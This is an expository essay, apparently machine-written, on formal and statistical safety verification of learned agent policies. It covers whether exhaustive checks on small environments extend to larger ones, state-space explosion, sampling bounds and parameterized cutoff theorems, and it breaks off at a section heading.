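# Whether exhaustive safety checks on small environments extend to larger agent environments

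## What an exhaustive check on a small environment proves

Model checking is a family of algorithms that decide whether a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers mostly use it on hardware and software, but researchers now also apply it to agents that learn their own behaviour, such as a neural network that drives a taxi around a simulated town. If the environment is small enough, a computer can check every situation the agent could get into, and either prove that the agent never does some forbidden thing or calculate how likely it is to do it. Most environments in which people would want such a guarantee are far too large for this, because the number of situations multiplies with each added object or variable. A proof from a small environment can support conclusions about a larger one only with further premises, and it is hard to find out whether those premises are true of a learned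 agent.

### States, policies and properties

A state is a complete description of the modelled situation at one moment. In Frozen Lake, a standard exercise for learning agents, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice, with holes in four tiles, to reach a goal. The state is little more than the agent's position. In a taxi model, the state would also include the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, and how many jobs the taxi has finished.

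A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. On the frozen lake, a step goes where the agent intended about a third of the time, and otherwise the agent slides to one side. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

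A policy is the rule that picks the agent's action in each state. Here it is usually a neural network that takes in numbers describing the state and outputs a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains such networks by trial and error on a reward signal. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP has no choices left. The ice is still slippery, so chance remains, but each state now has a single probability distribution over next states. The result is the induced Markov chain, which the model checker analyzes.

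A safety property requires that the agent never reaches a bad state, or reaches one with at most a stated probability. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses the example of a robot that must not collide. In the usual notation, P≤0.01(◇ collision) means that the probability of ever colliding is at most 1%. The stronger requirement P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) means that, with probability at least 99%, the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way. A reward function is a poor substitute for either, because a penalty for collisions trades them off against progress without limiting how often they happen.

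### How the check runs

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, connected trained networks to Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance. Their tool builds the induced Markov chain piece by piece:

1. Take the starting state.
2. Feed it to the policy network and read off the action.
3. Look up in the MDP every state that can follow that action with a probability above zero, and record each of these transitions.
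4. Do the same for every state that has not come up before, and stop when nothing new appears.
5. Mark the bad states and compute the probability of reaching one from the start.

The last step is to solve a system of linear equations. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is bad and 0 if no path from s leads to a bad state. For every other state, x(s) is the average of x over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state, and the answer is the value of x at the starting state. Storm solves the equations numerically, so "exact" here means exact up to a small numerical error.

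The search finds every state the agent can reach under the policy because it follows every possible sequence of transitions. The network's size and internal design don't matter, because the procedure uses only the action the network outputs. The search also skips states that the policy never reaches. The Frozen Lake policy that Gross and colleagues trained reached 14 of the model's 17 states, and the agent fell into the water with probability 0.18. A taxi policy reached only 252 of 8,576 states.

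In a later paper, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applies the tool to a more practical case, the upkeep of three bridges. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9, and the three share a budget that refills every four years. Each year, a network decides whether to leave, patch up, overhaul or replace each bridge. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The trained policy can reach 27,856 of those states, and the whole check took 51 seconds. It found a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge will fail within twenty years, compared with zero under the best possible policy.

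That figure describes a model, and most of the model's deterioration rates are artificial, so Gross advises caution with the absolute numbers. The proof also applies only to one exact policy. When the network's top-ranked action isn't available (the budget may not cover it), the tool substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so the check covers the network together with this rule. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give a more drastic example. Some policies choose actions at random, with different probabilities, and the earlier version of the tool assumed that the agent always takes the most likely one. On the Atari game Crazy Climber, this gave a collision probability of 0. When Gross and Spieker included every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability, they got 1. The two methods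 agreed on the other two games they tried, so the shortcut is often harmless, but a result proved for a similar policy can be completely wrong for the actual one.

The method also assumes a policy without memory and a finite set of discrete states. Agents that keep a record of past events, as most agents built on language models do, need separate treatment.

### A corridor that passes ten times and then fails

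In one example, an agent has to cross a corridor of n cells, and its policy is always to step forward. At each cell it has a 0.1% chance of falling, regardless of what happened before. The safety property is that the probability of falling anywhere along the corridor is at most 1%.

The check is short enough to do by hand. There is one state per cell, plus one for having fallen and one for having got across. Let x be the probability of falling at a given cell or any later one. Then x equals 0.001 plus 0.999 times its value at the next cell, and x is 0 on the far side. Working back from the far side gives a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of falling while crossing n cells.

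| Length of corridor | Probability of falling | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | passes |
| 5 | 0.499% | passes |
| 10 | 0.996% | passes |
| 11 | 1.09% | fails |
| 20 | 1.98% | fails |
| 100 | 9.52% | fails |

Every length from 1 to 10 passes and length 11 fails, even though the policy is the same and the eleventh cell is no more dangerous than the first. Someone who had checked only the first ten lengths would have ten correct proofs and could easily conclude, wrongly, that length 11 would pass too.

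The probabilities climb by about a tenth of a percentage point per cell, so I think anyone who looked at them, and not only at the verdicts, would see the failure coming. But predicting it requires knowing how one more cell changes the probability, and the ten passes don't contain that information. One line of algebra provides it for the corridor, but there is usually no such formula for a neural network among several moving obstacles.

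Whether a result carries over to longer corridors also depends on the property checked. If the limit were 0.1% for each cell crossed, the same agent would satisfy it at every length. If the chance of falling at each cell were exactly zero, "the agent never falls" would be true of every corridor. A fixed limit on the total risk fails to carry over when each cell adds to that risk.

### Testing, sampling and single decisions

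Ordinary testing means running the agent repeatedly and watching for failures. In the corridor of length 11, a hundred runs will show no falls about one time in three, so an agent can violate the limit and still have a clean test record.

Statistical model checking does the same thing more rigorously. It estimates the probability from simulated runs and attaches a confidence interval, which at 95% confidence must contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools don't meet this requirement, often because they use textbook approximations whose intervals miss the true value too often for some probabilities. The Okamoto bound does meet it. To get within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, it requires at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)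 runs. For 95% confidence and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, that is about 1.8 million runs. The corridor of length 10 clears its limit by less than 0.005 of a percentage point, and a margin that small requires roughly 900 million runs. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which can need fewer runs when the probability is close to 0 or 1, but this case would still need millions, whereas the exhaustive check solves ten small equations.

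But that formula doesn't include the number of states, and the simulation doesn't have to store them. Someone who has a simulator of the large environment and can accept a confidence level instead of a proof can sample the large environment directly and skip the small one. An argument from small to large is only worthwhile when sampling isn't enough, for instance because the failure is too rare to show up in any practical number of runs, or because the claim has to cover a whole range of environments at once.

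A third kind of method examines the network itself, one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort the field along three axes:

- **Paradigm.** A method is either formal, in which case it delivers a proof, or probabilistic, in which case it delivers a statement with some stated confidence.
- **Temporal scope.** Step-wise methods analyse a single decision. Multi-step methods analyse what happens when the policy and the environment act on each other over time.
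- **Strength of guarantee.** A sound method never passes an unsafe policy. A complete one also settles every case, where an incomplete one may end without a verdict.

In these terms the exhaustive check is formal and multi-step, and on a finite model it is both sound and complete. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison are multi-step, and Marzari and colleagues describe the step-wise tools as the most mature. A typical step-wise question is whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever choose to drive forward, given some bounded amount of sensor noise. Step-wise analysis covers a whole continuous region of inputs at once, which an exhaustive check can't do, and it needs no model of the environment, but it leaves out everything that happens after the decision. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every single step and still become unsafe as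 errors compound over a long run. In the corridor, a step-wise analysis would find the same harmless decision in every cell at every length and would not detect that length 11 breaks the limit.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype compressed its large decision table into 45 small neural networks that issue turn advisories. Many papers have studied properties of these networks such as "if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, pointed out that such properties don't show that the aircraft stay apart, since that also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the networks advise in the following seconds. They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid and worked backwards from every possible collision, looking for a path that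 began with the aircraft safely apart. Even under the favorable assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advisories and an intruder that only flies straight, they found collisions, which also occurred in the original, unrounded system. The rounded system passed under tighter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

### Three senses of "larger"

Only the corridor's length grew. The corridor belongs to an environment family, a set of environments made from one template by changing a parameter. This is the mildest way for an environment to be larger, because the variables keep their meaning and the difference between two members can be described in a sentence. A larger environment is not necessarily more dangerous. In the bridge study, Gross checked the same policy with budget caps of 9, 10 and 11, and the chance of ever running out of money fell from about two in a million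 to about half in a million as the cap rose.

Each added agent brings its own position and behaviour into the state and becomes part of the other agents' surroundings. Two delivery robots that each provably never get stuck when alone in a building can still block each other in a doorway, and the one-robot model contains no state in which this happens. The network's design may also be an obstacle, because a network built to receive the position of one other robot has no input for a second. Marzari and colleagues list it as an open question when checking agents one by one is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

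Finally, the larger environment may contain new kinds of objects or follow different rules. The corridor might get a door, or a draught that pushes the agent sideways. No value of n adds a door to the model, so the small check didn't test the agent in any situation with one. The real world is nearly always larger than a model in this sense. For example, the bridge model treats inspectors' ratings as the true condition of each bridge, but real inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. Marzari and colleagues list mismatch between model and reality as one of the field's unsolved problems. They also consider it unsettled whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy in its environment, or to a whole set of possible environments.

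A claim that a safety result "scales" could refer to any of these. Evidence that a property holds in a longer corridor is at best weak evidence that it holds when the environment has a door.

### The extension argument

As far as I can see, any argument that gives us more than a hunch that a safety result from a small environment holds in a larger one must have roughly the following form.

Premise 1: The policy has the safety property in the small environment.

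Premise 2: The large environment stands in a stated relation to the small one.

The third premise is that this relation preserves the property. If the policy has the property in the small environment and acts in the large one as the relation requires, then it has the property there too.

Premise 4: The learned policy does act as the relation requires, including in states that nobody has checked.

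Conclusion: The policy has the safety property in the large environment.

Within the limits of the model, the exhaustive check establishes Premise 1 about as firmly as anything in this area can be established, but it provides no support for the other three premises.

Premise 2 is a model of how the large environment relates to the small one. The relation might match each state of the large environment with a state of the small one, or describe the large environment as an assembly of small ones. It tends to be easy to write down when only a parameter changes, but when the large environment has new kinds of objects, it is often unclear what the relation would be.

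The corridor example fails premise 3, which is purely mathematical. The relation between ten cells and eleven is clear, and the policy does in the eleventh cell exactly what it did in the other ten. But adding a cell doesn't preserve a fixed ceiling on the total risk. It would preserve "never falls" if the new cell carried no risk of its own. So whether a relation is good enough depends on which property it has to preserve.

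Learning makes premise 4 in particular hard to establish. If a programmer writes the rule "step forward in every cell", the word "every" covers cell 11. A trained network computes an action from the cell's number instead of following a written rule, so its outputs for cells 1 to 10 don't determine its output for cell 11.

In Gross's study of weight-space programming, a language model writes a small network's weights directly as numbers. Six of the networks drove a taxi on a five-by-five grid with limited fuel, and an exhaustive check showed that all six complete two jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks, unaltered, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The number of jobs in this model only determines when an episode ends, so the two environments behave identically until the second delivery. The two networks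 failed in states where two jobs are already done. These states lie beyond the goal in the two-job model, so the first check did not cover what the networks do there.

Six networks and one task are a small sample, and Gross acknowledges that the language models may have seen this environment during training, so I wouldn't rely on the four-to-two ratio. The case does show that Premise 4 can fail completely even when Premise 1 is true and Premise 2 is nearly trivial. Gross could tell the good networks from the bad ones because three jobs still produce only 16,496 states, which is few enough to check every one, so an environment this small doesn't need the extension argument.

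## How the number of states grows with the environment

Gross could exhaustively check the taxi model with three jobs because only the taxi moves in it. When other things move too, the number of states grows exponentially and soon becomes too large for any computer to check. Researchers call this state-space explosion.

### A grid with moving hazards

Suppose an agent and k hazards move around on an n by n grid, and any of them may share a cell. A state records where each of them is. The agent and each hazard have n² possible positions, and every combination is a different state, so there are (n²)ᵏ⁺¹ states.

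| Side of the grid | Hazards | States | Time at a million states a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4,096 | 4 milliseconds |
| 10 | 2 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 10 | 5 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 20 | 5 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | 130 years |

Doubling the side of the grid with five hazards multiplies the number of states by 4⁶, or 4,096. The count grows faster with the number of hazards, k, because k is in the exponent. On the ten-by-ten grid, each additional hazard multiplies the count by 100. If the state includes a clock, extending its limit from 20 to 40 only doubles the count.

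Memory usually runs out before time does. A probability is usually stored in eight bytes, so storing one for each of 10¹² states takes eight terabytes. That figure excludes the transitions between states. If each of five hazards can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 joint moves, and the checker has to consider all of them in nearly every state.

The property being checked can also add states. Checking that the agent visits six checkpoints in any order without a collision requires recording which ones it has visited, which multiplies the number of states by up to 2⁶ = 64. Marzari and colleagues warn that, for temporal logic properties in general, the model combined with the property can be exponentially larger than the original model.

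The smallest environments can be a poor guide to how fast the number of states grows. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) reports the number of reachable states in small networks of spiking neurons, which imitate biological nerve cells. These networks aren't agents, but their states multiply in the same way. In a version of the model without recovery periods, one neuron had 6 states and a chain of two had 23. At that ratio, a chain of four would have about 340 states, but it had 6,917 because neurons further down the chain receive more varied input. With recovery periods, the count rose from 18 for one neuron to 362,289 for four. The count also depended on how the neurons were wired. Three neurons in a chain had 13,180 states, while three in a converging arrangement had 65.

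### Run times in the bridge study

Gross's study of bridge maintenance is a good place to see what this costs for a trained policy. On paper, ten condition ratings for each of three bridges, eleven budget levels and the time counters give about 1.8 million combinations, of which 156,579 can occur. A fourth bridge would multiply the paper count by ten and raise the number of joint maintenance decisions from 64 to 256. Gross put four questions to the same trained network, each about the probability that something ever happens within twenty years:

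| Event | Probability | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51.1 s |
| A bridge becomes critical | 11.9% | 13,766 | 100,444 | 20.1 s |
| A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 5,174 | 31,494 | 6.5 s |
| The budget runs out | about 0.0001% | 27,033 | 216,187 | 56.6 s |

The sizes differ even though the policy is the same, because the search stops at any state that settles the question. For instance, once a bridge is in poor condition, the third question is answered on that path. Checking for events that tend to happen early therefore takes less computation than checking for rare disasters.

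The first check in the bridge study handled about 545 states a second on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a million states a second looks generous. At the study's pace, the ten-by-ten grid would take half an hour with two hazards and 58 years with five. A faster implementation would help, but even a thousandfold speed-up would allow only one or two more hazards in the same time. Run time also depends on more than the number of states. When Gross fed the network a constant in place of the current year of the budget cycle, to see how much the policy relied on it, the chains were no larger than before (18,218 to 27,210 states), but the runs took longer, between 1,788 and 2,540 seconds.

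Another of these experiments concerns the length of the plan. Gross changed the network's date input so that every year looked like one of the last four. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%, because the policy had learned to save on maintenance towards the end, when a collapse after year twenty does not reduce its reward. A forty-year model would have only about twice as many states, and given this result, checking it would be much better than extrapolating from the twenty-year model.

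### Getting by with fewer states

COOL-MC builds only the states that the policy can reach, which cut the number of states in the bridge model by a factor of less than six. The number of transitions fell much further, from 51 million to 227,468, because the policy selects one joint decision in each state out of as many as 63. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), another of Gross's case studies, both the full model and the policy's chain were small enough to check. The results for the policy agreed with the bounds from the full model, which is some reassurance for cases where only the policy's chain is small enough to check.

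But fixing the policy removes only the agent's choices. The hazards still move at random, and if they can wander anywhere, nearly all of their joint positions remain reachable whatever the agent does. Five hazards on the ten-by-ten grid have 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ joint positions, so the checker would face about ten billion states even if the agent never left its starting cell. Fixing the policy can therefore reduce the number of states by at most a factor of 100, and adding one more hazard would cancel that reduction.

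Decision diagrams store the states more compactly. A checker can write each state as a string of bits and represent a set of states as a graph that tests one bit after another, keeping only one copy of any identical parts. The set of all 10¹² grid states needs almost no graph, because membership doesn't depend on any bit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM*, mention checks of this kind on systems with over 10³⁰ states, but those checks didn't compute probabilities. In probabilistic checks, diagrams had handled over 10¹⁰ states in some cases but were often slow or impractical.

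The corridor from the first section shows why. A diagram can merge all the cells when it only records whether the agent can still fall, because the answer is yes in every cell. It can't merge any of them when it records the probability of falling before the end, because that probability is different in every cell. PRISM is a widely used model checker for probabilistic systems. Its guide *Computation engines* warns that diagrams often perform poorly when a model or its solution contains many distinct probabilities. The documentation of Storm, the checker inside COOL-MC, describes its diagram engine as quick at building structured models but slower at the numerical work. Diagrams can also fail on regular models. In the experiments of Zandian Jazi and colleagues, they exceeded their two-gigabyte limit on a network of five neurons.

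As a rule of thumb, PRISM's developers expect the default engine to handle 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC. With decision diagrams, some of their case studies reached 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ states. The grid with five hazards has more states than any of these.

Symmetry reduction uses the fact that some objects are interchangeable. If the five hazards all move by the same rule, it doesn't matter which of them is in which cell, only which cells they occupy. The ten-by-ten grid then has about 9.2 billion states instead of 10¹², roughly a hundredfold reduction. The reduction is larger with more hazards, but not by enough to stop the number of states from growing. With ten hazards, about 4 × 10¹⁵ states remain.

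A neural network can make this reduction invalid. The network usually receives the positions of hazard 1 and hazard 2 as separate inputs, and ordinary training doesn't force it to choose the same action when the two hazards swap positions. If it chooses different actions, the two situations can lead to different futures, so the checker can't validly merge them. Gross found a similar asymmetry in the bridge policy, whose output reacted most strongly to the condition of bridge 1 even when bridge 2 was the one in poor repair. The three bridges weren't identical, so no exact symmetry was lost, but Gross suggests a network design that treats its inputs interchangeably. Such a design would also make symmetry reduction valid for identical objects.

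Partial order reduction removes redundant orderings. If three independent processes each take one step, there are six possible orders and eight states along the way, counting the first and last. All six orders end in the same state, so a checker that follows only one of them visits four states. This mainly suits asynchronous systems, where the processes take turns in no fixed order (*Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions*, 2009). On the grid everyone moves at once, so there are no orders to discard.

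Reduction methods need stricter conditions for models with both chance and choices, because discarding one order of steps can change the probabilities. Suppose one process tosses a coin and another writes down a guess. A checker might treat these steps as independent and keep only the order in which the guess comes first, so the guess is right half the time. But if the toss comes first and the guesser can see the result, the guess can always be right. Timmer, Stoelinga and van de Pol (2010), in *Confluence Reduction for Probabilistic Systems (extended version)*, faced the related problem that a random step does not lead to a single state. They therefore let their method discard orderings only around steps with one certain outcome, and still got significant reductions for leader-election protocols. They also observed that far fewer reduction techniques existed for probabilistic systems than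 for ordinary ones. The issue hardly arises for a single agent with a fixed policy, because the induced Markov chain contains no choices and so no alternative orders.

### Analysing the network over regions of inputs

If there are too many states to visit one by one, or if positions and speeds are continuous, researchers can group states into regions and determine what the network can do anywhere in a region. The step-wise analysis from the first section does this, but it has its own drawback.

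Most of these networks consist of neurons that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. If the pattern of on and off neurons were known, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods could answer the question quickly. But m neurons have up to 2ᵐ patterns. The taxi networks in Gross's weight-space study have two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so they have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The bridge policy has 2,048 hidden neurons. Few of these patterns can occur within a small region, and good tools rule out most patterns early.

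No tool is likely to be fast in the worst case, because the problem is NP-hard, a result Marzari and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. The problem is this hard because such networks can encode logical formulas. If m inputs are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)) works as an "and", since it outputs 1 exactly when all of them are 1. (The language models in Gross's study used this building block to write rules into their networks.) Since 1 − g works as a "not", any logical formula can be turned into a network, with some extra neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Checking whether any input in the region produces the output 1 then means checking whether the formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

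This result doesn't mean that every real policy is hard to analyse, because a trained network needn't resemble a difficult formula. But the run times collected by Marzari and colleagues show how long an exact answer can take. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every input on which the network makes an unsafe decision. An approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of that unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. On a harder task, in which an aircraft has to rejoin a formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 78.7% of the unsafe region. These figures are for mapping all unsafe inputs, which is harder than finding one, and they concern only single decisions.

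An ordinary exhaustive check avoids this analysis because it queries the network one state at a time. A check that groups states into regions has fewer cases to cover, but it must analyze the network over each region, so the total time is the number of regions multiplied by the time per analysis. The positions of an agent and five hazards are twelve numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives 10¹² regions, which would take about 32,000 years to analyze at one second per region. Using fewer, larger regions reduces the number of analyses but makes each one harder, because more neurons can be either on or off within a region.

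The analysis also gets harder as it follows the agent over more steps. If the network picks different actions in different parts of a region, the analysis has to split the region and follow each part. If every piece splits in two at each step, there are about a million pieces after twenty steps. The analysis can instead cover the pieces with one simple shape, but this includes states the agent can't reach, and the error tends to grow with the number of steps. The method may then report that a collision is possible when it isn't. Using one abstract model for many environments, which a later section covers, depends on controlling this error.

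### What follows when a check cannot finish

State-space explosion doesn't make a finished check any weaker. A proof that covers 10⁸ states is as good as a proof that covers 17, provided that both models are right. The explosion only restricts which environments can have such a proof. If a checker runs out of memory before it finds a bad state, it hasn't shown that the agent is safe, and it hasn't provided evidence of danger either. (A bad state found along the way is still a valid counterexample, since the rest of the search can't make it unreachable.)

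Researchers can exhaustively check only small environments, which tend to have few moving objects. Failures that require several objects to be in the wrong places at once have fewer chances to occur there. Even if a policy passes in every environment researchers can check, those environments may be a badly skewed sample of the ones people care about.

### Whether sampling fills the gap

Statistical model checking doesn't have to store the states. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) introduced a version for trained agents, in which a neural network makes all the choices during the simulated runs. Klauck tested it on Racetrack, a simplified driving task, and presents it as a lightweight way to handle neural networks and large state spaces together.

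How well sampling works depends mostly on how rare the failures are. Suppose that a run on the ten-by-ten grid with five hazards lasts 100 steps and the simulator manages a million steps a second. If a run fails with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when N is about 3/p. If one run in a million fails, that means three million runs, or five minutes of computing, compared with twelve days for the exhaustive check. If one run in a billion fails, sampling takes three and a half days. If one in ten billion fails, it takes 35 days, and the exhaustive check is faster, provided it fits into memory.

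This many runs gives only a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Measuring the failure probability to within a tenth of its value takes roughly 384/p runs, nearly 130 times as many. That estimate uses one of the textbook approximations that Budde and colleagues warn against, so it is good enough for planning but not for a guarantee. The runs are independent, so a thousand computers can share them with almost no loss of efficiency.

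Larger environments also need longer runs. Going from corner to corner takes at least 6 moves on the four-by-four grid and 38 on the twenty-by-twenty one. This growth is modest, but run length becomes a serious problem when the property has no time limit, because every simulation has to stop, and a run without a collision in its first 100 steps may have one at step 101. For some models, we can show that nothing bad can happen after a certain point, but this again requires an argument about states the simulation didn't visit. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem, including for worst-case methods.

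Sampling also needs a probability for everything that happens. If the grid contains another driver whose moves have no known probabilities, a model checker can treat those moves as open choices and compute the worst case. A simulation needs an assumption about how the driver behaves, and its estimate holds only under that assumption.

Sampling is usually enough for moderately rare failures, but no number of clean runs can prove that a failure is impossible. If three million runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about one in a million, which would still allow about a thousand failures in a billion runs.

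## When checking a few small sizes settles every larger size

For some families of environments, there is a proof that checking a few small members settles whether all the larger ones are safe. For example, checking two trains can establish that no number of trains will collide in a shared tunnel, provided the signal works in a certain way. These proofs cover only families whose agents affect each other in restricted ways, and no fixed number of checked sizes is enough for every family.

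### A policy that first fails at size k + 1

An agent stands on a ledge to the right of a corridor's first cell. It has to step left into the corridor and then walk forward through n cells to the far side. If it steps left from inside the corridor, it falls. The state includes a step counter, which starts at 0, goes up by one with every step, and wraps around to 0 after k. The policy is to step left when the counter is 0 and forward otherwise, and nothing is random.

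If the corridor has n cells and n is at most k, the agent steps left at count 0, steps forward at counts 1 to n, and gets across. If it has k + 1 cells, the agent enters the last one just as the counter wraps around to 0, so it steps left again and falls. An eight-bit counter wraps around after 255, so exhaustive checks succeed for lengths 1 to 255 and fail at length 256. With a sixteen-bit counter, the first failure is at length 65,536.

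In the corridor from the first section, the risk rose with every added cell. Here the probability of falling is 0 at every length up to k and 1 at k + 1, so the results up to k give no sign of the failure at k + 1.

But someone who knows how the agent works can still find a sufficient size. The policy depends only on the counter, which has k + 1 values. If the agent gets through k + 1 cells without falling, it must have entered two cells with the same count, and from then on its behaviour repeats. So checking the lengths up to k + 1 settles every length. A general rule like this, which takes a description of the agents and returns a large enough size, would be very useful.

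### Why there is no general rule

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no such rule exists. The proof appeared in a paper of just three pages, according to *Two three pages papers* (2012), a short piece in a volume for Kozen's sixtieth birthday. Namjoshi, in *Symmetry and Completeness in the Analysis of Parameterized Systems*, summarizes the theorem: no algorithm can decide for every family whether all its members are correct, even if the members consist of identical processes with finitely many states. (A process is a component that runs a fixed program, and for present purposes it can be an agent.)

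Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches a proof that uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can tell, for every machine and input, whether the machine will ever reach its final state. Esparza's construction turns this question into one about a row of identical processes:

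1. Each process simulates one cell of the tape. It stores the symbol in the cell, whether the machine's head is there, and if so, which state the machine is in. This takes only finitely many states.
2. When the head moves, the process sends a message to its left or right neighbour.
3. The bad event is that some process records the machine's final state.

If the machine reaches its final state, it uses some finite number of cells, N. Rows with fewer than N processes run out of tape and stay safe, while rows with N or more reach the bad event. If the machine never reaches its final state, rows of every length are safe. An algorithm that decided safety for all lengths would therefore also decide whether the machine ever reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do in general.

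The same argument rules out any computable formula for a sufficient size. If one existed, we could use it to get a size for the row of processes, exhaustively check every row up to that size, and again find out whether the machine reaches its final state. Namjoshi notes in a footnote that it is easy to construct incorrect protocols that fail only at large sizes, and that these sizes don't depend on the structure of the individual process.

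The theorem doesn't rule out a proof for a particular family. Whether an algorithm exists for a whole class of families depends heavily on how the processes communicate. Esparza's construction needs each process to have a left and a right neighbour. For anonymous crowds, whose members have no identities and no fixed neighbours, there is an algorithm even if every member can broadcast to all the others. It works because extra members can't prevent a failure: if a crowd can reach a bad state, so can the same crowd with more members. The algorithm starts from all crowds that contain a member in a bad state and works backwards, adding every crowd that can reach one of these in a single step. It can represent this infinite set by its finitely many smallest crowds, and another theorem guarantees that the set eventually stops growing. The algorithm then checks whether the set contains a possible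 starting crowd.

This can take an extremely long time. Esparza reports that, with broadcasts, the worst-case run time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, and therefore faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Small changes to the communication can also make the problem undecidable, so that no algorithm solves it in every case. Aminof, Kotek and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems*, note that this happens for simple safety properties when processes pass messages one way around a ring. In a token ring, processes pass around a token that lets its holder act. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) gives an example in which a ring of four reproduces the behaviour of a ring of five, with one process left out. But it cites a proof that the general problem becomes undecidable once the token can carry a single bit of information.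 *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) proves an undecidability result by simulating a machine with two counters, using the number of processes in a particular state to store each counter's value.

### How to prove a cutoff

A cutoff is a size c such that any property that holds in every system with at most c agents provably holds in every larger system too. To prove that c is a cutoff, we can show how to turn any failing run of a larger system into a failing run of a system with at most c agents. Then if the small systems have no failing runs, the larger ones have none either.

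Emerson and Kahlon (2000), in *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few*, showed that checking a few small sizes settles every larger size for processes that affect each other's moves only through guards, which are conditions on the states of the other processes. A disjunctive guard requires at least one other process to be in one of a given set of states. For instance, a delivery robot might be allowed to leave its dock only if some other robot is in the corridor. A conjunctive guard requires every other process to be in one of the given states, as when a robot may enter a doorway only if every other robot is docked or waiting.

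If each process has |U| possible states, then |U| + 2 processes suffice for disjunctive guards and properties about pairs of processes, such as "no two robots are ever in the doorway together". Suppose that robots 1 and 2 do meet in the doorway in a run with a hundred robots. We can construct a smaller run with the same outcome:

1. Keep robots 1 and 2 and let them make exactly the same moves as before.
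2. List all the states that the other 98 robots visit during the run.
3. For each state on the list, add one helper. The helper copies the robot that got there first and then stays there for good.

Whenever a robot in the large run was in a state that satisfied a guard, the small run has robot 1, robot 2 or a helper in that state. Every guard that held in the large run therefore holds in the small run, and robots 1 and 2 can still meet in the doorway. There are at most |U| helpers, so the small run has at most |U| + 2 robots. The argument also requires that adding a robot never makes a run impossible. This holds for disjunctive guards because the new robot can stay in its initial state and can't make any guard false.

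With conjunctive guards, a new robot could block the others. Emerson and Kahlon therefore require every conjunctive guard to allow the initial state, so that a robot that hasn't moved never blocks the others. Their January 2000 report also gives a bound of |U| + 2 for these guards, though a later version revised that figure. For disjunctive guards, Aminof and colleagues proved that the bound is tight, so no smaller number works for all such systems.

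Even a small cutoff can leave many joint states to check. For robots with five states each, the cutoff is seven, and seven robots have up to 5⁷ = 78,125 joint states. For robots with ten states each, the cutoff is twelve and there are up to 10¹² joint states, the same number as for the ten-by-ten grid with five hazards. Aminof and colleagues found that a direct construction, which represents the possible behaviours at all sizes in one automaton, can be much smaller. Its size grows with 2^|U|, which is only 1,024 for robots with ten states. They believe theirs was the first proof that checking up to a cutoff isn't always the most efficient method.

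Emerson and Kahlon also found a shortcut for properties that must hold in every possible future. An algorithm first works out which states a process can reach in a system of any size. It then deletes the moves whose guards can never hold and removes the guards from the rest, since enough other processes could always satisfy them. After that, checking one or two processes is enough.

### When two agents are enough

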